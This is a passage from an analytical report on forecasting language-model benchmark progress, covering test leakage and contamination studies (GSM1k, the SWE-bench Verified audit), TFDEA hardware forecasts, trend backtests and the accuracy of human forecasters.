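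An inflated older record has the opposite effect, lowering the mean γ and delaying the forecast. If the true middle score were 54%, the mean γ would be 1.338 instead of 1.271, and the forecast would move from year 2.93 to year 2.77. An inflated record can also hide later progress. If a model without leakage scores 71% in year 3, it beats the true record of 66% by five points, but it never joins the frontier because the recorded best is 72%.

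### Equal and growing leakage

Leakage doesn't have to affect the newest model most. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and solves the rest at its true rate p. Then

score = m + (1 − m)p

With true records of 40%, 60% and 72%, different patterns of memorisation give different rates:

| Share memorised in years 0, 1 and 2 | Measured records | Mean γ | Forecast for a measured 90% |
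|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40%, 60%, 72% | 1.271 | year 2.93 |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 46%, 64%, 74.8% | 1.222 | year 2.92 |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 40%, 64%, 77.6% | 1.303 | year 2.56 |
| 20%, 10%, 0% | 52%, 64%, 72% | 1.151 | year 3.59 |

When leakage is equal across models, it lowers the growth factor because memorised answers add more points to a weak model, which would otherwise have got more of those questions wrong. The forecast date barely changes, since the higher starting score offsets the slower rate. The rate rises if leakage grows over time and falls if it shrinks.

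The share of questions a model fails is (1 − m)(1 − p). If m is the same for every model, the factor (1 − m) cancels when the forecaster divides one year's share of failures by another's. In both of the first two rows, failures fall by 53% in two years. A forecaster who suspects equal leakage can therefore use the proportional fall in failures as a check, though this works only if the leaked questions are as hard as the rest.

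On an old public test, leakage seems most likely to grow over time, because copies and discussions of its questions accumulate online and newer models train on more of them. Better filtering of training data could reverse this trend.

### A rewritten test of grade-school mathematics

The best way to measure leakage is to give models new questions that are equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers drafted 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Of these, 1,419 passed a check in which another person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and 1,375 passed a further review. The researchers then discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, which left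 1,205 problems in the new test, called GSM1k.

Several checks suggest that the two tests are about equally hard:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8k, scored about the same on both tests.

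The timed test is weak evidence because the standard deviations were around one problem, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. The two old models add little evidence, since models this weak solve few problems on either test.

The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral family did worse on them, while the leading models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. A gap of one or two points for a single model means little, because at a score of 80% the standard error of the difference between two tests of about 1,200 questions is 1.6 points.

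These results suggest that leakage hardly distorted the overall GSM8k frontier in 2024, because the best models were the least affected. A frontier by model size was more affected. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times the parameters. Correcting Phi-2's score would therefore lower that frontier without removing the model's advantage. Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. This supports the concern that selecting the highest scores also selects inflated ones.

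Memorisation explains only part of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8k test text, which should be higher if the model has seen it. The rank correlation between this likelihood and the drop on GSM1k was 0.36. A version of Mistral trained with feedback on its reasoning steps had one of the most inflated scores but a fairly low likelihood. The Llemma models had a high likelihood and almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8k examples in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark or used benchmark scores to choose which model version to release. So the drop measures the combined effect of several ways a score can be inflated, and finding a leaked item doesn't prove that it raised the score.

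Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95% on it. A forecaster shouldn't assume that models trained since then have never seen its questions.

### Newer models that had practised for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether newer models looked better because they had trained for the kind of task in the test. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted

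score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pre-training compute, c is the compute at which scores start to rise above random guessing, α is the gain from further compute and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same task-specific examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained much more from the extra training.

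Two further experiments make it more likely that practice caused the lead. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave this training to only some of the older models, which then led the untrained ones by 9 and 22 points. Training both groups removed the leads. The second experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by which answer the model considers the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no clear lead on either test in that format, but a lead appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as in MMLU. Because the questions were the same in both formats, practice with multiple-choice questions explains the lead much better than memorised answers do.

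This matters most for a frontier based on training compute. A forecaster who saw newer models score 19 points higher with the same compute would attribute the gain to more efficient algorithms, but after the equal training, newer models improved that frontier only modestly. The unadjusted rate could still predict next year's published scores better than the adjusted rate if developers keep finding ways to train models for the benchmark, though that source of growth ends once all models are fully trained for it.

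Similarly, the first scores on a new benchmark may be too low if nobody has trained models for its unfamiliar format, and the rapid rise that follows may partly reflect training for that format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that base models did poorly on an unfamiliar test of medical diagnosis but were about as accurate as doctors after training for the task.

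### Did AIME scores jump after the questions came out?

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses a different test that requires no new questions or training. It compares scores on the 2025 AIME, the American mathematics competition, with the same models' scores on MATH-500, an older mathematics test:

log-odds(AIME score) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500 score) + δ × P + noise

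P is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the AIME questions became public, and 0 for earlier ones. If later models had seen the questions, they should do better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make δ positive. The estimate used 90 results from the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups share, and it was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The paper finds no clear sign of inflation but doesn't rule out a modest amount.

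This is weak evidence in either direction. The AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. All the models came out after MATH-500, and if newer models had also seen more of its questions, the comparison would understate the AIME inflation. A positive δ could also come from better training for hard problems, which would raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores. A forecaster can easily repeat this comparison on most pairs of benchmarks, but it seems better suited to spotting a large jump than to correcting a score by a few points.

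### SWE-bench Verified had two faults at once

SWE-bench Verified had both leakage and faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit, conducted after the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The audit covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem.

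They found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the task description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the task and its solution, and tried different prompts to draw out details. One automated judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given the details away. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks, and Gemini did so from little more than a task's identifier.

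The two faults interact, because a model that has memorised the original fix has a large advantage when a test requires something that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI also found that models that had already seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but didn't estimate how many points this added.

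If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems without leakage, the highest possible score without leakage would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. With that ceiling, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds per year, compared with 0.7 for a ceiling of 100%. The faulty tests therefore made progress look slower, while leakage probably made it look faster, and the published scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

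Later scores passed that supposed ceiling. Kaliaperumal's list includes an independent result of 97.0% from July. If it covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Leakage could explain much of this. But the engineers may also have flagged some problems that could be passed, and a strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. An unexpectedly high score on broken tasks is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to work out how much of the score to subtract for leakage.

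Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems, and its major harness changes in February 2026 created a break in its series in the same month as the audit. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of leakage on SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement, but later discovered how many of its tasks were broken.

### What overlap checks and rewritten items miss

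Developers can search for leakage in their own training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It checked for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning, which can catch paraphrases that string matching misses. The comparison left out the answers, so a document that gives away an answer without resembling the question could still pass. It also covered only the new training tasks, so it wouldn't find test items that the underlying model had already seen. Outsiders usually can't run such a check because they don't have the training data.

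A forecaster without access to the training data can compare scores on old and new items. The difference between the two is

gap = inflation on the old items + extra difficulty of the new items

If a model scores 80% on the old items and 74% on new ones, the six-point gap could come from leakage, harder questions or both. Comparing the gaps of other models helps separate these causes. Some Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k, which suggests that the new problems were slightly easier and that the drops measured in other models understate how much leakage inflated their GSM8k scores. This assumes that leakage did not affect the Claude models' GSM8k scores.

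Comparing scores on old and rewritten items also measures only the advantage specific to the old items. Training on thousands of similar school problems raises both scores, so the gap stays small even though this practice has raised the frontier. Changing only the numbers in an old question makes it easier to keep the difficulty constant, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers a tiny part of the possible problems. A model may also still benefit from a solution method it remembers.

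### Private and renewed tests

A private test keeps questions off the public web, but anyone testing a closed model must still send them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers typically don't train on questions sent this way, but they kept some finished problems out of GSM1k in case the benchmark leaked. Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks or tuning through repeated submissions. It also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the questions.

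Regularly renewing a test gives its questions less time to leak. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, FreshBench, built from new text and questions about later events, such as a president's approval rating on a given date. Its results show that recent text doesn't always contain new information. GPT-4o classified about 98% of the sampled Wikipedia texts as historical, compared with 8% of the BBC news texts. A new article on the history of India, for example, can mostly repeat what was already in a model's training data.

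The difficulty of new text can also change over time. Around March 2024, scientific papers suddenly became easier for language models to predict. Zhu and colleagues suspect that researchers had begun to write more like ChatGPT, which would explain the change without any improvement in the models.

Every renewal of the questions breaks the series of scores used for forecasting. Suppose the record would have risen from 60% to 72% on the old edition, but the new edition is 5 points harder for every model, so the new record-holder scores only 67%. Comparing the published records gives a γ of 67/60, or 1.12, instead of 1.2. Running the old record-holder on the new edition gives 55%, and 67/55 is 1.22, much closer to the true rate. Testers therefore need to keep old models available and rerun the former record-holders whenever the questions change.

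### Training every model before the test

Equal training addresses the advantage of having practised the task, which new questions do not remove, but its effect depends heavily on the training material. When Wang and Heckel trained one small mathematics model on about 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. This kind of correction can be larger than the inflation it is meant to remove.

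Their alternative needs only one example with an answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times and gets a reward when an answer matches its most frequent one. Changing the example moved the MATH-500 score by less than one point. Before this training, models adapted for mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points above their shared base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although models trained on a stronger model's answers (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) kept a lead.

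The 27 points may overstate the effect of familiarity, because Wang and Heckel took the original scores from other papers, whose test settings could have differed. They also checked whether their method overfits by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half, and the scores were nearly identical. That check can't detect answers memorised before the experiment, since both halves had been public for equally long. The extra training might also help a model recall those answers.

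Outsiders also can't apply this method to closed models, which set most of the records, because it requires the model's weights. Forecasters often have only a rough idea of how much leakage has inflated the latest record, so it is safer to calculate the forecast for several plausible corrections. In the example with a 72% record, the forecast date for a score of 90% is year 2.93 with no correction, 3.28 after subtracting 3 points from the record, and 3.76 after subtracting 6.

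## How accurate have these forecasts been?

TFDEA's track record is in forecasting hardware such as aircraft, displays and computers. For language-model benchmarks, the evidence on accuracy comes from S-curves that predict scores from release date or training compute, and from people's own forecasts.

### Aircraft and supercomputers

Inman and colleagues compared TFDEA with a regression model that Joseph Martino had published for US jet fighters. Both methods used fighters introduced between 1944 and 1960 to predict when those introduced between 1960 and 1982 would first fly, and TFDEA's predictions were closer to the actual dates. The forecasts extended up to 22 years past the data, much further than most benchmark forecasts do. But the test used only one cutoff date and covered only one type of product, and two of the three researchers had helped to develop TFDEA.

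Across six earlier applications, Lim and Anderson found that segmented rates forecast better than a single rate. Their comparison was more thorough because it used a rolling origin. With data from 1990 to 2010, for example, the analyst uses only the data up to 2000 to predict later products, records the errors, then repeats this from 2001. A single unusual year then has less influence on the result.

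However, Lim and Anderson proposed segments because a single rate had given dates that were too early or too late in some earlier applications. If those applications were among the six, Lim and Anderson already knew which errors the new method had to fix, so a new application would be a stronger test. TFDEA's record on hardware is also mixed. Of the 85 flat-panel displays described earlier, 76 came out after their forecast dates.

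A forecast published in advance can't benefit from hindsight. In *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, Lim, Anderson and Shott (2014) used TFDEA to predict when a computer would reach one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second. They compared three designs and concluded that two could reach that speed between early 2021 and late 2022, including the hybrid design, which combines ordinary processors with accelerators such as graphics chips.

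In May 2022, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory became the first machine to pass one exaflop on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. It is a hybrid system, so the forecast was right about the date and the design.

Extrapolating speed alone would have been less accurate. The TOP500 record rose from about 60 gigaflops in June 1993 to about 34 petaflops in June 2013, a factor of 1.94 a year. At that rate, an exaflop machine would have appeared in mid-2018, almost four years too early. Lim and colleagues also considered energy efficiency, which may explain their later date. Their forecast is one of the better pieces of evidence for TFDEA, but it is only one success, and its two-year range is the spread between different designs, not an interval with a stated probability.

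Hardware progress is easier to forecast than benchmark progress because measures such as computer speed have no ceiling, so a constant growth factor can hold for decades.

The hold-out tests are also easier than forecasting benchmark scores, because they cover only products that eventually appeared and test only the predicted dates. If TFDEA had predicted a design for 1970 and nobody ever built it, the data would not include that failure. A benchmark has a record score on every date, including dates by which forecasters expected progress that did not happen.

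### One-step and two-step forecasts

The most detailed test on language models is a backtest that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025. They compared six forecasting methods on 38 open-weight models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Two of the methods use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from release date or training compute.

The other four take two steps. The first is a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of ability, and the second is an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability:

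- PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. In earlier research it accounted for about 80% of that variation.
- Elo is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, based on visitors' votes. It doesn't saturate, but a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool.

The methods also fit their curves to different sets of models. A one-step method uses only frontier models. A two-step method fits its straight line to frontier models, because the aim is to predict the best models. It fits its S-curve to all models, since ability should translate into scores in the same way for every model.

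For release date t, the two steps are

ability = ct + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

score = σ(cet + de + f)

This is an S-curve in time, or a straight line in log-odds, as in the one-step method. The two methods can therefore make the same forecasts in principle, and differ only in the data that determine the curve's slope and position. Each benchmark has only a handful of record-holders, so using data from other benchmarks and weaker models could help considerably.

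Pimpale and colleagues measured the error only on frontier models in each later group. These are the root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses:

| Measure of ability | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the error of the date-based forecast by about a third. Forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute in both two-step versions, but slightly less accurate in the one-step version. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects both better algorithms and growing compute.

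These differences are less certain than they look, because each group of about ten models contains few record-holders. Some test windows were also as short as two months. On the S-curve used earlier, where log-odds rise by 2 a year, the record moves by at most about 8 points in two months. A forecast of no change would then be off by 8 points or less, about the same as the best of the six methods. Pimpale and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so their backtest ranks the methods without showing that any of them is useful over such short periods.

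### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three harder benchmarks by predicting Elo from release date and benchmark scores from Elo. They chose Elo over PC-1 because nearly every leading model has a public Elo rating. The three benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions; and RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1.

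The high-elicitation forecasts predict the best public score, whatever software and prompts a developer uses to get it. The low-elicitation forecasts predict what a model can do with the forecasters' own simple tools. RE-Bench has only a low-elicitation forecast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. For the programming benchmark's starting score, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports 62% in December 2024. This allows a comparison with a forecast of no change:

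| Benchmark | Late 2024 | Forecast for January 2026 | End of 2025 | Forecast error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high | 19 points too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low | 47 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low | 0.52 too low |

Over this longer period, the method clearly beat "no change" on the first two benchmarks and slightly beat it on the third. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, but the forecast would have missed even if the model had scored zero on the other two, because its average would still have been 0.81.

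Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the effect of reasoning models. The forecasts did turn out too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but not for SWE-bench Verified. They also noted that developers had put far less effort into improving results on Cybench than on SWE-bench. If that effort later increased, Cybench scores would have risen faster than the earlier trend predicted.

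The 80.9% score may not measure programming ability well, because SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests and leaked solutions. Epoch AI thought faulty tasks probably hadn't capped scores at 80%, because 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model in its own runs. The forecast was for the published record, so it was six points too high whatever the cause of the lower score.

The low-elicitation forecast of 54% on SWE-bench Verified is harder to check, because someone would have to run the models of late 2025 with the original study's simple tools and its limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. In that study, the simple tools lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 62.2% to 33%, a loss of 1.2 in log-odds. If the loss was still that large, a best score of 80.9% would correspond to about 56% with the simple tools, close to the forecast. But newer models may depend less on elaborate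 software, in which case the forecast was too low.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The first score above 90% in Kaliaperumal's list is 95.0%, for Claude Fable 5. That model came out on 1 July 2026, only four months after the central forecast. The list is selective, so another model may have passed 90% earlier.

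The forecast was that RE-Bench scores would reach 1 around December 2026, and the five-task result passed that level about a year earlier. That is still within the forecast's 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. The interval is almost eight years wide, which fairly reflects how little data was available but makes it of little use for planning.

### Forecasts from training compute

Older research predicts scores from compute instead of dates. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises a study by David Owen of 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. The largest used about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

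Owen estimated each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters and amount of training data. He then converted the loss into scaled compute, the least training compute that would achieve the same loss with the best balance of model size and data. This makes models more comparable, since developers often train small models on more data than is optimal for training because small models are cheaper to run. He then fitted S-curves from scaled compute to benchmark scores.

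Owen backtested forecasts on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, by removing the models with the most compute and predicting their scores from the rest. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error on overall scores was 6 percentage points. The error increased as the forecast reached further ahead.

Scores on single tasks were much harder to predict than overall scores. Owen could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but the errors were far larger for a minority, especially tasks with multiple-choice scoring. On some tasks, scores stay near zero or the guessing level for a long time and then jump. A jump on one task barely affects an overall score because it is averaged with the other tasks. The method still predicted single-task scores better than random guesses or the task's average score did.

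The steep rises also limit the method's use on new benchmarks that look almost impossible, where forecasters most need predictions. If all the existing models score near the bottom of the curve, their scores contain little information about where the steep part begins.

Owen's 6-point error can't be compared directly with Pimpale and colleagues' 8.2 points, because he used average errors instead of root-mean-square errors and split the models by compute instead of date. When models are split by compute, the fitted data can include small models that came out after the large ones in the test, so the forecast can reflect methods newer than the models it predicts.

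A compute-based forecast also has to predict when developers will use that much compute. A tenfold increase takes about 30 months if compute doubles every nine months, the rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite for large training runs, but about 20 months if it doubles every six. On the S-curve where log-odds rise by 2 a year, that ten-month difference could move the record from 50% to 84%, so uncertainty about compute growth can cause a forecast error far larger than the 6-point error.

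A test like Owen's is hardly possible for recent models because many have no public compute estimate. In Costa's audit of 62 systems, this was true of 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those released in 2026. Owen's study is now mainly useful as evidence that average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks.

### A small test on SWE-bench Verified

Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* includes a held-out test of a problem-solving method, not of forecasting. The test was whether a small model solves more school mathematics problems when it answers each one four times and takes the most common answer. On 100 new problems, the score rose from 58% to 62%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.48).

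Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to all 14 SWE-bench Verified scores up to July 2026 and estimated that the odds of success grow by a factor of 5.8 a year. The R² of 0.78 measures how well the trend fits those scores, not how well it would have predicted them. He treats the rate as an indication of scale rather than a stable law.

His list does allow a simple backtest. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 knew two of its scores, 49.0% from October 2024 and 74.9% from August 2025. Three simple rules give these forecasts:

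| Rule | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 75% |
| Straight line in points | 83% | 103% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 81% | 91% |
| Actual score in the list | 76.8% | 97.0% |

Over three months, predicting no change was the most accurate rule. Over eleven months, it was off by 22 percentage points, while the log-odds line was off by 6. The straight line in percentage points gave a score above 100%, but capping it at 100% would have reduced the error to 3 points. Near the ceiling, a crude rule can look accurate because there is little room left for error. The log-odds line predicted three times as many failures as there were, and the capped line predicted none.

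The November comparison also depends on which of two published results is used. Against the 80.9% that Epoch AI gives for the end of the year, the log-odds line is within two points and "no change" is off by six, which reverses the ranking of the rules.

Like most backtests, this test is weakened by hindsight, because anyone who sets it up now knows that progress continued until July 2026 and can choose the starting point accordingly. Two scores are also the minimum for a trend, so the example can show how the comparison works but not which rule is best.

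### How well have people done?

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the platform Hypermind to predict scores for June 2022. The participants were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. One benchmark was MMLU, and the other was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports the results:

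| Benchmark | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

On MATH, the forecasters did only a little better than a prediction of "no change" would have. They had considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected an even lower score than they did.

The error on MATH is understandable, because the benchmark was only a few months old at the time. Its makers had found that scores rose very slowly with model size, so extrapolating from compute would probably have failed too. The result came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which combined extra training on technical text with better ways of producing and selecting answers.

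Extending a straight line through the MATH scores of 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022 gives about 85% for June 2023, and a line in log-odds gives about 88%. Steinhardt's research group expected progress to slow to about 60% of its previous pace, based partly on the history of other benchmarks. After considering other arguments, Steinhardt settled on median forecasts of 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU.

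The results, about 69% and 86%, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. For MATH, his judgement was far better than either line. Percentiles this close to the middle are a good result, but two results are too few to show that his forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell within his stated ranges as often as he claimed.

Later in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted progress on the same two benchmarks. According to Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters again underestimated progress, while Steinhardt argues that machine-learning researchers did reasonably well. Knowing the field seems to have mattered more than having a good general forecasting record.

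The institute now surveys experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question asked respondents which of three scenarios, of slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match reality. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute agreed to correct this. A scenario can be the best match without coming true in detail, so it can be hard to say whether such a forecast came true, and we can infer little from the answers about the score on any benchmark.

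A survey of 421 people provides the best recent test. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how it collected predictions for the end of 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared the results, including how many respondents had given 80% intervals that contained the final score:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
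|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average, compared with 40 for a forecast of no change. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of experts. Yet they underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld, while overestimating them on SWE-bench Verified. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her own benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high.

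The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly a coincidence. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported record jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards, so combining the two sets of forecasts gave a more accurate median than either set alone. The 24% score came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's best measurement for o3 was 18.7%.

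Some respondents said they based their Cybench forecasts on a general impression that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because these could suggest a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks. A trend line leaves out such considerations, which would have been an advantage here.

Pimpale and colleagues' trend forecast was almost identical to the survey median on SWE-bench Verified (87% and 88%) and slightly more accurate on Cybench (66% and 62%). The survey respondents did much better on RE-Bench, where the trend used results from testers who had put little effort into elicitation. The survey closed before Pimpale and colleagues published, so timing did not put the trend at a disadvantage. These comparisons offer little evidence that either a formal method or an informed group of people forecasts better.

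### What would a fair backtest require?

Leaving later models out of a backtest is the obvious requirement, but later information can enter in less visible ways:

- Abilities and difficulties: if an index uses 2026 scores to estimate how able the models of 2024 were, a forecast "from 2024" already contains some of the answer. The Rosetta Stone forecast from October 2024 is a fair test only if its whole scale comes from scores available by then.
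- Ratings: an Elo rating from today's Arena includes votes against newer models. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated PC-1 from the data available at each cutoff and left out the benchmark they were predicting, but they describe no similar step for Elo.
- Choice of benchmarks: researchers tend to backtest on benchmarks that are still popular, which are often those on which models made steady progress. A forecaster at the time had to choose without knowing this.
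- Choice of method: if someone tries six methods and reports the one with the smallest error, that error is probably too low. The winner needs another test on data that played no part in its selection.

Forecasts by language models are harder to evaluate because a model may have read about the outcome during training. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on AI systems that predict world events, found that one model appeared to set a record only because it used knowledge of later events more effectively than its rivals. A similar backtest on benchmark scores would have to use a model whose training ended before the backtest's cutoff date.

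The surest protection is to publish the forecast before the result. Amin's comparison of SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond comes close to this. Amin fitted a line to 34 models in March 2026 and kept five models from April out of the fit:

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

From Claude Opus 4.7's score of 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the line predicts 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, 2.9 points below the actual score. The error is small, but the 95% prediction interval was 16.2 points either way, from 75% to 108%, which is above the maximum possible score. Almost any score a leading model could plausibly get would have counted as a success. The line also can't predict a new model's GPQA score until its SWE-bench score is known.

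### Baselines, intervals and independent results

An error means little without a comparison. One common measure is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of a simple baseline)

A skill of 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026 have a skill of 0.68 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.66 on Cybench and 0.23 on RE-Bench, measured against a baseline of "no change". A straight line in log-odds would be a more demanding baseline over a year of rapid progress, although "no change" is the more demanding of the two over two or three months.

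If a forecaster gives many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the result. Very wide intervals can pass this test without being useful, so a proper scoring rule is better for comparing forecasters. It gives the best expected score to someone who states their real beliefs. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance that a record will pass 90% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

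In the survey for 2025, 81% of the 684 intervals for benchmark scores contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of intervals suggests, because there were only five results. If one of them had been unusually high, more than a hundred intervals could have missed it. With five independent results, the standard error of an 80% coverage rate is about 18 percentage points, and with 40 it is still about 6.

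Even results on different models may not be independent. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's measurements of task length. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from only 1.85 sources of equal size. An error in METR's tasks or calculations could therefore affect most of the evidence, and testing a forecast against all 52 results wouldn't reveal it. Costa wants every dated forecast to come with a backtest specified in advance and scored with a proper scoring rule or by interval coverage.

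The rule for deciding the result should also be firm. The 2025 survey counted only first attempts on SWE-bench Verified, so it excluded OpenAI's reported 71.7% for o3, which used the best of five attempts. OSWorld was a harder case because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch AI also revised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its comparison, and this revision doubled the median forecast's error.

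None of the studies meets all of these conditions:

| Test | How it separates past and future | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFDEA on jet fighters | One cutoff date | Regression | A single type of product |
| Segmented TFDEA | Several cutoff dates | TFDEA with a single rate | Known errors inspired the method |
| Owen's compute study | Amount of compute | Chance and task averages | Newer models can inform older results |
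| Pimpale and colleagues' backtest | Three cutoff dates | Six methods with each other | Short windows and few records |
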